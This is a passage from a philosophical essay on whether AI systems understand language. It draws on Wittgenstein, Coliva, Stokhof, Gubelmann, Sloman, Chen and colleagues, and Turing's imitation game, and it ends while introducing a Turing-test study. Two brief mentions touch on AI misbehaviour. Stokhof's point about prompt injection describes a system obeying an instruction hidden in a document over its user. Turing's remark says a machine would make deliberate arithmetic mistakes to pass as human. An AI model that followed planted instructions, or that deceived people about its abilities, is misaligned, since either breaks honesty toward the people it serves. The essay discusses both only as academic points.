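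Perhaps there is a better definition that nobody has found yet. Coliva rejects enjoyment as the defining feature of games because people play some games without enjoying them and enjoy many things that aren't games. She also thinks that two thousand years of failing to define knowledge should make philosophers suspect the method, which is some evidence but not proof. Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, argues that Wittgenstein was mainly asking what people have to know to use a general word. We learn "game" from examples and use it well without a definition. But games might still have a common feature that we haven't noticed, just as people used the word "gold" long before anyone knew about its atoms. Family resemblance shows that understanding need not have a defining feature, but it might still have one.

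### Clusters, prototypes, open texture and vagueness

Four other ideas often get mixed up with family resemblance.

A cluster concept, which is how the philosopher Aaron Sloman treated understanding, comes with a loose list of features, and different selections from the list can be enough. Hommen discusses an example from the philosopher Renford Bambrough, who imagined five objects and five features, A to E. Each object has four of the features and lacks a different one:

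ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE

Bambrough illustrated family resemblance with five objects. No feature belongs to all five, but any two of them share three. Coliva's version is looser, because two members of a family may share no features, as with tennis and playing with dolls, and there is no list, fixed in advance, of which features count.

The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis explained family resemblance in 1975 using prototypes. In a prototype theory, a thing belongs to a category if it is similar enough to a central example. If a robin is the central example of a bird, a sparrow is close to the centre and a penguin is further out. Coliva's families have no centre, so a new game could qualify by resembling solitaire even if it were nothing like football or chess. If an adult human is the prototype of something that understands, a language model has to resemble an adult human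 to qualify. In a family without a centre, it might qualify by resembling a child, a dog or something else that we already say understands.

Friedrich Waismann, a collaborator of Wittgenstein, used the term "open texture" for a word's openness to cases that nobody had in mind when it acquired its use. Coliva's example is "husband", which now also applies to a man married to another man. Every husband previously had a wife, so a word can be open to new cases even when all its past cases share a feature. Other words are closed, such as "cardinal number", which is defined by the strict rule of starting with 1 and repeatedly adding 1. Hommen cites Wittgenstein's contrast between this term and "number", which mathematicians have extended to fractions, irrational numbers and complex numbers. "Understands" looks more like "number", since its use developed long before language models existed.

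Vagueness can occur along a single scale. Yellow shades into orange with no exact point separating them, although plenty of things are clearly yellow. Wittgenstein didn't regard blurred edges as a defect. "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction, and people could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. We can draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, but a word is usable without one.

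### Having no essence and coming in degrees

It is tempting to run these two ideas together, but a concept can have either without the other.

Suppose a youth club gives a badge to everyone who passes any four of five tests. Five members might each fail a different test, like Bambrough's five objects, so that there is no test all five have passed. Having the badge is still all or nothing. The members arguably do have something in common, since they all passed four tests, but this isn't the kind of essence that sceptics about AI need. They need a particular feature whose absence settles the matter, and a member can fail any one of the tests and still have the badge.

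Tallness is the opposite case. A single feature, height, makes a person tall, and height comes in degrees.

The claim that understanding comes in degrees and the claim that it has no essence are separate, and neither establishes the other. Searle, for example, accepted degrees of understanding but held that computers have no understanding at all. The lack of an essence would undermine arguments of the form "it lacks this one feature, so it doesn't understand", whereas degrees would undermine the demand for a plain yes or no.

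### Criteria and symptoms

Even if a word has no definition, some evidence for applying it is closer to its meaning than other evidence. In Wittgenstein's example, experience teaches us that rain tends to come when the barometer falls, so a falling barometer is a symptom of rain. The look of rain and the feeling of wet and cold are criteria, because they belong to what we mean by the word. Criteria can still mislead us, as when a sprinkler on a roof convinces someone indoors that it is raining. The sprinkler can give a false appearance of rain only because that appearance is part of how we use the word.

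This sense of "criterion" is narrower than the usual one, which covers any condition that counts for or against applying a word. For understanding, many of the criteria in the *Investigations* are things people do. A man doesn't understand a word if it means nothing to him and he can do nothing with it, and he only thinks he understands it if he uses it wrongly. The flash of insight that makes someone exclaim "Now I know how to go on!" is less important. Wittgenstein imagines a person who keeps having such flashes but can never go on, and we wouldn't say that this person keeps understanding.

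Reto Gubelmann makes a similar point about the brain processes that go with reading in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). To find these processes, scientists first have to know who can read, and they find that out by giving people unfamiliar texts. The processes therefore start out as symptoms of reading. If that is right, a measurement inside a language model can't be the original test of understanding, because researchers need clear cases of understanding before they can say what the measurement indicates.

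This may change, however. Wittgenstein noted that scientific definitions fluctuate, so what we observe accompanying a phenomenon today may define it tomorrow. If scientists learned enough about the mechanisms of understanding, they might come to treat a particular mechanism as a criterion, and good answers produced by a different mechanism would no longer count as understanding.

### Coliva on knowledge and understanding

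Coliva distinguishes at least four uses of "I know". A swimmer knows how to swim but may be unable to explain how. Someone who knows how to use a word can often explain its use. A person who says "I know there are 100 books on the shelves" has counted them and could be wrong. "I know I am in pain" is odder, because the speaker hasn't gathered evidence. On Wittgenstein's account, the speaker is only reminding us that we accept people's word about their own sensations.

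In her view, philosophers get into trouble when they judge one use by the standards of another. For example, a chicken-sexer reliably tells male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. A philosopher who starts from cases in which people recognise things around them will say that the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male, while one who starts from mathematics, where knowing often requires a proof, will deny it. Each theory is right about some cases but goes wrong when extended to all of them.

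She treats understanding similarly. A person may understand a word by using it properly, explaining it, translating it, knowing where it comes from, or grasping what it adds to a poem. Many children can use words they can't define. A classicist may translate Latin expertly but be unable to hold a conversation in it, so even the ability to converse isn't required in every case.

What counts as understanding varies even more outside language. Understanding an event in nature may mean knowing its causes, and understanding what a friend did may mean knowing her reasons. Understanding a proof involves following its steps or seeing how to continue, and understanding a theory involves applying it or explaining it to different audiences. People try to understand a foreign culture by putting themselves in someone else's place, and understanding a joke requires reacting to it in the right way.

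Coliva uses this list to defuse several disputes. For example, philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding on to another by telling. Telling someone the causes of an event may help them understand it, but explaining a joke rarely makes anyone laugh. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be true. Understanding causes may require a true account of them, but truth matters little to getting a joke.

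Current language models satisfy some entries on the list. They translate well and can explain what words mean, but it is doubtful that they find anything funny. Coliva suggests that how much linguistic understanding someone has depends roughly on how many entries they satisfy. This measure is crude because the list is provisional and leaves open whether knowing a word's origin should count for as much as being able to use it.

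A defender of essences could reply that these are all forms of one thing, such as grasping how parts fit together. Coliva argues that common cores like this tend to be either too thin to pick out the concept or too thick to cover every case. "Grasping how parts fit together" suits proofs and causes well, but doesn't easily fit being moved by music. The defender can then say that "understanding" music is a different sense of the word, and keep the essence for a smaller group of cases. Coliva's list doesn't rule this out. To resist it, she needs the links between the cases to be strong enough to unite them in one concept, and she presents her account as a first sketch.

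### If everything resembles everything

A well-known objection to family resemblance is that everything resembles everything else in some respect. If resembling one member were enough to fall under a concept, war would count as a game and a thermostat would count as understanding the weather.

Coliva accepts that a family resemblance concept could in principle spread without limit, but argues that in practice it won't, because people extend words to new cases to meet their needs, and those needs are very unlikely to lead them to include everything. For example, we don't normally call wars games, presumably because they kill people. Deadliness usually counts against calling something a game, but it doesn't rule it out, since Russian roulette is a game and can kill its players.

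This explains why we don't keep extending words to new cases without limit, but not where we should stop, and people's needs conflict. A company selling a tutoring program may find it useful to say that it understands algebra. A teacher deciding whether to leave a class alone with the program may want to reserve "understands" for something that notices when a pupil is confused. Coliva's account can show that they want the word for different purposes, but not whose use we should adopt.

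The choice isn't arbitrary, though. As Hommen explains, Bambrough thought Wittgenstein had found a middle way between realism and nominalism. Realists held that the things a general word applies to must share a feature, while nominalists held that they need share only the name. On Bambrough's reading, real similarities between games justify using one word for them, even though no single feature is common to them all. In the same way, the teacher and the company can both check whether the program notices confused pupils, whatever they decide to call it.

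### What Wittgenstein said about machines

The *Investigations* contains a few remarks on whether machines could have minds. In one, Wittgenstein says that we can say something sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. When we look at a stone, we can't imagine how anyone could think it has sensations. When we look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty disappears, and "pain seems able to get a foothold".

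Elsewhere he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and says that the human body comes about as close as anything could to being such a machine. To the objection that a machine surely can't think, he replies that this isn't an empirical claim. He says that we call something thinking only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that we also say it of dolls and spirits, although he had earlier called talk of dolls in pain a secondary use of the word "pain".

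These remarks don't necessarily rule out thinking machines, because they describe how people use a word, and that use can change. They also leave open how much likeness is enough, and in what respects. A chatbot's conversation is a lot like a person's, but the rest of its existence is nothing like a person's life. The word "living" has no sharp boundary either. Friedland (2005), in *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap*, quotes another of Wittgenstein's remarks, that the concept of a living being is "as indeterminate as that of a language".

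The remarks also fit awkwardly with Coliva's view that no member of a family is more basic than another. In them, the human being looks very much like a central case with which we compare everything else. If so, "thinks" is more like a prototype concept than "game" is, and a machine would have to resemble humans in particular to count as thinking.

Producing words isn't enough of a resemblance to people for concepts like understanding to apply. Wittgenstein notes that we don't say a parrot or a gramophone talks to itself, because we say this only of something that can speak in the ordinary sense. A language model can do far more with words than either, but philosophers who take up Wittgenstein's ideas disagree about whether it does enough.

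### Stokhof on a concept that travels

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, treats understanding as an ability to do things in the right way. He says the concept "travels", meaning that people use the same word in many practices and what it requires changes somewhat from one to the next. We judge understanding of calculus differently in a school pupil, an engineer and a mathematics professor. Stokhof compares "understand" with "tall". Both words allow degrees and depend on whom we are comparing the person with. One child may be tall for a twelve-year-old, and another may understand something well for a four-year-old.

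On this account, understanding is closely connected to other abilities, such as deciding and caring. Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and shouldn't. It can respond to only one fact about his situation, so he says it doesn't understand.

Matching human performance is not enough to make a machine a participant in a human practice. Cheetahs run faster than any sprinter, but they don't take part in athletics. Stokhof suggests two further requirements. The practice has to matter to people, which is why ChatGPT drew a stronger reaction than the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The machine also needs a kind of autonomy, meaning that it does unexpected things that people can make sense of. For example, a good conversation partner raises a new topic that turns out to be relevant. A pocket calculator lacks this autonomy because it only follows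 rules we gave it, and a random-number generator lacks it because nobody could make sense of its unpredictable output.

Stokhof doubts that current systems have enough autonomy. One of his reasons is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document and the system follows it instead of the user's instructions. He argues that people can reflect on why they are being asked to do something, and refuse. But people also fall for fraudulent emails, so the difference looks like one of degree.

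Stokhof's stronger argument is about bodies. If a pupil can say that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say she knows where Amsterdam is. A correct answer normally counts as evidence of understanding because people who can give one can usually do other related things too. A chatbot that only produces text lacks many of these abilities, so Stokhof concludes that it doesn't understand language in the way humans do. We can still say that it "understands", but then we are "forking the concept", splitting it into a human branch and a machine branch.

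He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't combine speech with action, but he leaves open whether that would rejoin the branches. A system could console a grieving friend by writing a letter, where a person might embrace them in silence, and it isn't obvious that these are the same act. The gap is also narrower than his chatbot example suggests, since today's agents run programs and change files, and many models can read a map. They mainly lack physical action, and it is unclear how much of that a particular case of understanding requires, though finding Amsterdam on a map requires very little.

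Stokhof thinks much depends on whether people accept AI systems as participants in their practices. If they do, the concept of understanding will shift somewhat to include them. An obvious worry is that people might accept a chatbot because its fluent language fools them. Stokhof's partial answer is that a practice has a purpose, and the world limits what will serve it. People may welcome a program as a medical adviser, but if its advice makes patients worse, it is failing to serve the purpose of medical advice.

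### The case for a neural network that understands

Gubelmann also starts from abilities, and reaches a more favourable conclusion: a neural network could in principle understand language. He sets two conditions.

The first is that the system performs genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people do. He borrows the idea of such a task from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that has learned to press a button marked "banana" succeeds if it gets a banana, which we can describe without mentioning language. A translator succeeds only if the translation is correct, and we can't explain what makes it correct without talking about what the words mean.

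The second condition is flexibility, which distinguishes understanding from memorising or relying on shortcuts. Wittgenstein said that a pupil can read if she reads out a variety of texts that she couldn't have learned by heart. Gubelmann requires more for understanding a language. We wouldn't say that a program understands Chinese if it translates perfectly from Chinese into English but produces gibberish in the other direction and can't answer simple questions about a Chinese text. A human translator might also struggle with an unfamiliar task at first but would learn it with some practice, and Gubelmann expects the same of a machine.

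In 2022 Gubelmann judged that no existing model qualified as understanding language. BERT made nearly the same predictions for the missing word in "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", a mistake that nobody who knew English would make. It also needed extra training for each new kind of task, whereas people switch easily between joking, arguing and telling stories. These objections mostly no longer apply, because current assistants switch between such tasks within a single conversation and handle simple negation well. By Gubelmann's standards, there is a strong case that they understand language. The remaining doubt is whether they meet his further requirement that a system rarely make mistakes no competent speaker would make, because their performance is uneven.

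He rejects several further requirements, including consciousness. He argues that we find out whether someone understands the word "pain" by seeing whether they use it in the right situations, and that understanding the word is different from being in pain. He also denies that a system needs a full set of beliefs and desires to understand. If a dog runs indoors and fetches its favourite toy when told to, we happily say that it understood, without crediting it with everything that goes on in a human mind.

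Gubelmann responds to Bender and Koller's octopus by imagining that it has also been listening to two other islanders, one of whom fights off bears with sticks every day and describes how. The octopus could then give islander A excellent advice on fighting off a bear, having learned it from text alone. This undermines the prediction that the octopus must fail, but not the claim that it could succeed without understanding. To answer that claim, Gubelmann relies on Wittgenstein's view that, in most cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On this view, a system that has mastered the use of words needs no further connection to the world to understand them.

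Stokhof would say this takes too narrow a view of use. People use "stick" while picking sticks up, throwing them and burning them, and a system trained on text has learned only the verbal part. Gubelmann can point out that blind people talk competently about things they have never seen, and that developers can connect a language model to a camera. But blind people still take part in the rest of the practice, so their competence doesn't show that the verbal part alone is enough.

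Gubelmann concedes that most Wittgenstein scholars might reject his account. On their view, understanding a language involves being answerable to standards of correctness, a kind of normativity that in practice applies only to humans. When a child says "two sheeps", adults correct her, and she learns to correct herself and others. A language model can also correct its own grammar and a user's. Those scholars therefore have to explain what else being answerable to a standard involves, and why a machine couldn't have it.

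## Dividing the question by system, subject matter and criterion

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman made a similar demand of anyone who denied that machines could understand, asking them to describe precisely what was missing. He thought the question whether a machine *really* understands has no answer, because the everyday word covers a complex cluster of capabilities, and different people, animals and machines have different selections from it. Asking which of these capabilities real understanding requires credits the word with "spurious precision". Sloman wanted to describe how a given system resembles and differs from a human mind, and what follows from each difference, without expecting any English word to label the result.

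### Sloman's conditions and a current agent

Sloman agreed with Searle that behaviour isn't enough. He imagined a programmer with extraordinary foresight who stores an answer to every question the examiners will ask. The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar case against behavioural tests. Such a program would pass, but we can't infer from that how it would handle a question nobody foresaw, so we need to know how a machine produces its answers before we rely on it.

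Sloman's list of conditions describes a system that uses symbols to refer to things in some world. For a simple computer, that world consists of numbers, the locations in its memory and the patterns stored there. He argued that ordinary computers already met several of the conditions without any AI program. We can compare a current agent against the list using the example of one that has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery.

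Some of the symbols must be simple and others built from them by rules, and the meaning of a complex symbol must depend on its parts and their arrangement. The agent works in English and in programming languages, which both have this structure. It writes different code when told to apply a discount before adding the delivery charge than when told to add the charge first. The system must also be able to examine, compare and change the symbols themselves. The agent does this when it compares two versions of a program or renames a variable throughout, although it receives text as tokens, which don't show the individual letters of a word.

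Some symbols must refer to objects, and others to properties, relations or actions. Sloman gave a simple causal definition of reference inside a machine, by which a symbol refers to an object if it makes the machine's activities involve that object, and names an action if it makes the machine perform it. By this definition, a file name in the agent's command refers to the file, and "delete" means deletion. The shop's customers are a harder case, because the agent has access to them only as rows in a database. Sloman compared a program with a camera and mechanical arms to one with only a computer terminal, which he likened to a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. Such a program's links to the world are less direct and carry less information, but they are still causal. He thought that some causal link was necessary for thinking about a particular thing, such as the Tower of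 London.

The world must include abstract objects such as numbers. Sloman thought a machine could refer to a number by using a symbol the way people use number words to count and add, much as a young child does. The agent can add up charges, and it can write a short program to do the sum when its own arithmetic is unreliable.

The system also needs a way to express conditions. The agent follows commands such as "if the tests fail, undo the change". It can also state a conditional as a fact, such as "the shop charges again if a customer reloads the page". The simplest computer languages of 1985 couldn't state such facts. The agent can also treat the same sentence, such as "This order has two delivery charges", as something to find out, note down or prevent.

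The system must be able to tell true statements from false ones by examining its world, and to find and correct errors in what it has stored. Sloman noted that a computer may use 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", but nothing in its operations makes 1 mean "true". Logic is symmetrical, so the operations make just as much sense if we swap the meanings of 1 and 0, and of "and" and "or". Sloman suggested that the difference between true and false comes from how the system uses its statements. It keeps those that survive checking, and true ones generally allow it to achieve its goals by planning. For example, an agent treats truth and falsehood differently in this way if it guesses that the fault is in the discount code, runs a test and drops the guess when the result contradicts it.

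Inference means deriving new symbols from old ones, for instance so that true premises lead to true conclusions. The agent does this, reliably or not, when it works out from the order records which customers the fault could have affected.

A language should also be extendable. The agent can adopt a term that its user has just defined, or name a new function and keep using it. Sloman also had in mind concepts that can't be translated into the old vocabulary, as Einstein's "mass" can't be defined in Newton's terms. It is less clear that an agent forms such concepts while it works. Its weights usually stay fixed during a task, so anything new lasts only as long as the text or notes that contain it.

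The agent can use symbols to set out goals and think through possibilities, as when it writes a plan and works out what a change would break. It can also communicate, which Sloman treated as an extra because he thought a system has to represent things for its own use before it can tell anyone about them. A language model developed in the reverse order, since it learned from text people wrote for one another.

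### A servant without motives

What people understand matters to them, and the agent does less well on this point. Sloman held that information could matter to a machine only if the machine had desires and preferences of its own. It would need modules that create, change and compare goals and, for full flexibility, modules that produce new modules of these kinds. He argued that if such a machine built up its goals over years of experience, we could no longer say that it had only its programmer's or user's desires. The shop's agent creates subgoals, such as reading the payment code first, but they all serve a goal that someone else set, and it doesn't run long enough to develop others.

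Sloman thought a machine without motives could still understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but that people couldn't entrust it with tasks that require creativity and drive, such as managing a large company or minding children. He was probably wrong about creativity, since models now solve hard mathematical problems that people choose for them. Minding children is a better example. No set of instructions covers everything a toddler might do, and a good childminder notices a sudden silence in the next room because the child's safety matters to her. Developers could train a machine to notice silences too, but parents would have to trust that the training also covered other surprises. Having its own motives wouldn't make the machine trustworthy either, because they might conflict with the parents'.

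The agent meets most of Sloman's conditions, some only partly, and clearly lacks motives of the kind he described. He wouldn't have added these results up, since his list gives no weights and he thought it pointless to ask which combination is the right one. A critic may say that the list is too easy if an ordinary computer from 1985 meets much of it, but Sloman claimed only that such a computer, unlike a filing cabinet, attaches a primitive sort of meaning to its symbols. Searle would deny even that, because he wouldn't accept a causal definition of reference. Checking more conditions won't settle their disagreement about what reference is.

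Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, later explained why everyday mental words are so loose. An insect may have only mechanisms that respond automatically to its surroundings. Other animals can also consider what would happen if they did something, and people can monitor and redirect their own thinking. "Awareness" therefore can't mean the same thing for a flea as for a chimpanzee. Sloman expected better theories to refine such words, much as atomic theory refined the names of substances. We still talk about iron and carbon, but we now know they have isotopes. But because there are many kinds of mind and only one physical world, he expected a separate family of refined concepts for each kind of mind.

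*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) proposes a shorter list. It defines a machine's understanding of a statement as the degree to which the machine can check the statement, connect its terms to things already on record, derive consequences from it, act on it and report the limits of what it knows. Sloman's conditions cover most of these abilities but not the last. Reporting limits is a hard test for language models, which can answer confidently about things they have no information on.

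### Four levels of system

Several verdicts on the shop's agent depend on whether we count only the model as the agent or also include the software that carries out its commands. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which we can specify the system S in the question "Does S understand T?"

"ChatGPT" can refer to four kinds of system. It can mean a type of network (a base system), one trained version of that network (a trained system), that version with web search (an embedded system), or the model and its user together (a distributed system). The distributed system may understand something that neither the model nor the user understands alone. The human counterparts are, in order, the human species, the graduates of a language school, graduates with pencil and paper, and the scientific community.

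People often shift from one level to another. A model's wrong answer to a riddle is evidence about that one trained system, and a conclusion about language models in general needs further argument. The systems reply to Searle also changes the level, from the man to the man together with his rulebook. Commercial products make the levels harder to distinguish, because what looks like a single model may send each query to one of several models, and an outsider may not know which one answered.

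The subject T has to fit the evidence too. If a system correctly predicts how medium-sized objects fall in a vacuum, we can say it understands that much, but we would need further tests before saying it understands falling objects in general.

### Two core accounts and two further requirements

Chen and colleagues then describe two main accounts of understanding itself. On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do, such as make predictions or say what would have happened in other circumstances. On a model-based account, it is something inside the system, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the subject. An ability extends beyond any finite number of observed successes, so defenders of the ability-based account have to say how far to generalise from them. The model-based account has a different problem, since an internal representation may have no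 effect. If scientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a student who kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that he understood it. Some philosophers therefore require both the representation and the ability.

Either account can also require the right causal history (an etiological requirement). Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. A second Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that sessions with that person would have left it in exactly the same state. The therapist may seem to understand only the Alex it has met, even though its internal state fits both equally well.

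Understanding may also require experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if the girl can define the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experience may matter only as a cause. Perhaps nobody can form an accurate internal model of love without having loved, but the understanding would then consist in the model. Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are quite wrong.

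### The table and the formula

Whether a system counts as understanding depends heavily on the account of understanding used, as two programs described by Chen and colleagues show. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right, while EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t² and gets 76% right.

LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding is simply the score on that test, but its score depends on which times the examiner chose. Suppose the table has entries only for one, two and three seconds. LOOK-UP then has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. On a test containing only missing times, LOOK-UP would score zero. An ability-based account can therefore also favour EQUATION, if the ability includes handling new cases.

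EQUATION does better on a model-based account even where air resistance is negligible and both programs give the same answers. The formula represents how distance depends on time, so it captures the fact that doubling the time quadruples the distance. This relation is at best implicit in the table's numbers.

An etiological requirement gives a less tidy result. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it to particular objects that fell through the air, and even reflect the drag on them. That might be enough for understanding those falls, but hardly for gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. It has a suitable history if physicists worked out the formula from observations. But if a program that strings symbols together at random happened to produce the formula, anyone who insists on the right history will say that EQUATION understands nothing.

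Philosophers disagree about this sort of luck in people too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns the many errors in a book about Comanche history into truths. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand Comanche history. Duncan Pritchard objects that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method.

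A requirement of experience doesn't help to choose between the programs. Presumably neither experiences anything, so neither would understand.

EQUATION's formula isn't strictly true of anything that falls through air, so its mistakes also raise the question of whether a falsehood can provide understanding. Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, argues that many scientific models are false in this way and that this doesn't make them worse. For example, no real gas exactly obeys the ideal gas law, but scientists knowingly use it where the difference doesn't matter. A simplified model leaves out irrelevant details, which can make it easier to see how the important factors are related. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that a scientist who took the ideal gas law as literally true would have a defective understanding. EQUATION falls short by that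 standard, because it returns the same distance for a feather as for a cannonball and nothing in it marks where the formula stops working.

### Evidence for understanding and what constitutes it

The scientist who prefers LOOK-UP takes the test score to be at least part of what understanding is. Her colleague, who prefers EQUATION, takes it only as evidence of something else, in the way that a flushed face is evidence of a fever but the fever itself is a raised body temperature. If good performance constitutes understanding, no discovery about the mechanism of a system that performs well can show that it doesn't understand. If performance is only evidence, such a discovery can overturn the verdict, as when a teacher finds the answers written on a pupil's sleeve.

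Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers rarely equate understanding with a test score. Someone who tests a model on a few hundred reasoning problems usually wants to know whether it can reason in general, and designs some of the problems to be unlike anything in the training data. So even on an ability-based account, a score is only evidence of an ability that extends beyond the test. On a model-based account, performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, however long the test.

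A high score on the American bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who do well usually have relevant experience and can apply what they know to new cases. GPT-4, a model released in 2023, scored in the top 10%, but it had no experience of legal work, and its score may not have reflected the same ability to apply knowledge to new cases. The score might still have been evidence of legal understanding, but someone would have had to show that high scores indicate understanding in machines as well as in people.

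Chen and colleagues turn these distinctions into a procedure with five steps, which one could apply to the shop's agent as follows:

1. Specify the system, for example one trained model with access to the shop's code and order records.
2. Specify the subject. Here it is how the program calculates delivery charges, which is much narrower than "programming".
3. Choose an account of understanding and any requirements about history or experience. An ability-based choice would be the ability to predict what a change to the code will do.
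4. Compare the evidence with the claim, and narrow the claim if necessary. If every test involved orders from one country, the claim should cover only those orders.
5. Answer the question, which by now is specific enough for a yes or no.

The procedure doesn't determine which account to choose at the third step. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on what the system is for. Performance may matter most in a tool, internal structure in a system that scientists study to learn about chess or human thought, and history or experience in a therapist or companion. Someone who believes in a single essence will object that a system doesn't start or stop understanding when people find a new use for it. A defender of the framework can reply that a new use doesn't change the system's abilities, internal structure or history, only which of them we have reason to ask about.

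### What makes understanding better or worse

Each account has its own scale of depth. On a model-based account, a system that represents Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than one that represents only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better performance over a wider range of cases. On an etiological view, a system that has received pictures of strawberries as well as descriptions may understand them better than one that has only read about them, and if experience counts, a person who has tasted one may understand them better still. A system can move up one scale while moving down another, as when training on text from another model improves its performance but weakens its connection to the world. If developers repeat this over many generations of models, performance can collapse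 as well.

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) notes that philosophers widely accept degrees of understanding but usually treat knowledge as all or nothing. They disagree about what someone with a better understanding has more of, and in particular about how much someone can get wrong and still understand.

Elgin is more tolerant of falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her example of a child who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape, but the child understands evolution better than someone who thinks humans didn't evolve. Similarly, Copernicus thought that the Earth moves round the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers today describe how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other. Elgin counts each step as an advance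 in understanding, even though Copernicus's central claim was false.

Kvanvig holds that a false belief about a side issue only makes a person's understanding worse, but a false belief about something central rules it out. This prevents a coherent delusion from counting as understanding. It also seems to imply that Copernicus didn't understand the motion of the planets, and that one central mistake can rule out understanding no matter how many details are correct. Kvanvig's view also needs an explanation of what makes a belief central.

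Alison Hills says that understanding why something is so requires six abilities, each of which people can have to a greater or lesser degree. You must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion when given the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do each of the last two in similar cases. EQUATION can at most get from a time to a distance. A current chatbot can do all six for falling objects, at least in textbook cases. By Hills's standard, the chatbot has a much better claim to understand why things fall as they do, even if EQUATION calculates the distances more reliably.

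Even if understanding comes in degrees, people can still answer with a plain yes or no. *Explicating objectual understanding*, which is about understanding a whole subject, combines degrees with a threshold. How well people understand a subject depends on how well they can use a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified they are in relying on it. Above some threshold, we say that they understand. The threshold seems to change with the situation, as in Stokhof's example of calculus. A history student may meet the standard of her class but not that of a group of experts, even though her understanding is the same in both settings. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* treats such cases as a change in the standard of explanation that people require.

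Degrees are also useful for describing neural networks, whose successes and failures rarely support a simple yes or no. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable connections to the thing it represents and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal of understanding, because they don't explicitly explain things in terms of more basic ones and do little to unify what they represent.

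*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) measures depth and hold separately. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry behind an answer is, and hold is how reliably circuitry of that quality determines the answer. A model with great depth and little hold would be like a pupil who knows the right method for long division but often goes back to guessing. She might get the same average mark as a classmate who always uses a cruder method, but a teacher would need to help them in different ways.

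## Judging understanding by performance

Teachers often have only marks to judge students by, though marks don't tell them everything. Most judgements about whether AI systems understand likewise rest on how well they perform on tests. The best-known of these, the Turing test, is older than the field of AI.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He declined to begin by defining the original question's terms because, he argued, definitions based on ordinary use would leave the answer to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

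In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by describing his long hair, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator usually has to tell a machine from a person.

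Because the players only type, the machine doesn't need to sound or look human. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, just as he wouldn't penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem and adds 34,957 to 70,764. The player takes about 30 seconds to do the sum and answers 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

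Turing accepted that a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, so losing proves little. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70% figure is part of this separate forecast, not the pass mark. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he admitted that he couldn't drop it completely, since people would disagree about whether his question was a fair substitute. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that the two questions were not the same, only close enough for present purposes.

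His best argument that they are near enough comes from oral examinations. Examiners already use something like the game to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that anyone who demanded proof of inner feeling from the machine would have to demand it of other people too, and we normally assume that other people think.

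But an oral exam only has to separate students who understand from students who don't. A good result might not mean the same thing for a machine, as with GPT-4's score on the bar exam.

### What happened when people ran the test

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the system, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

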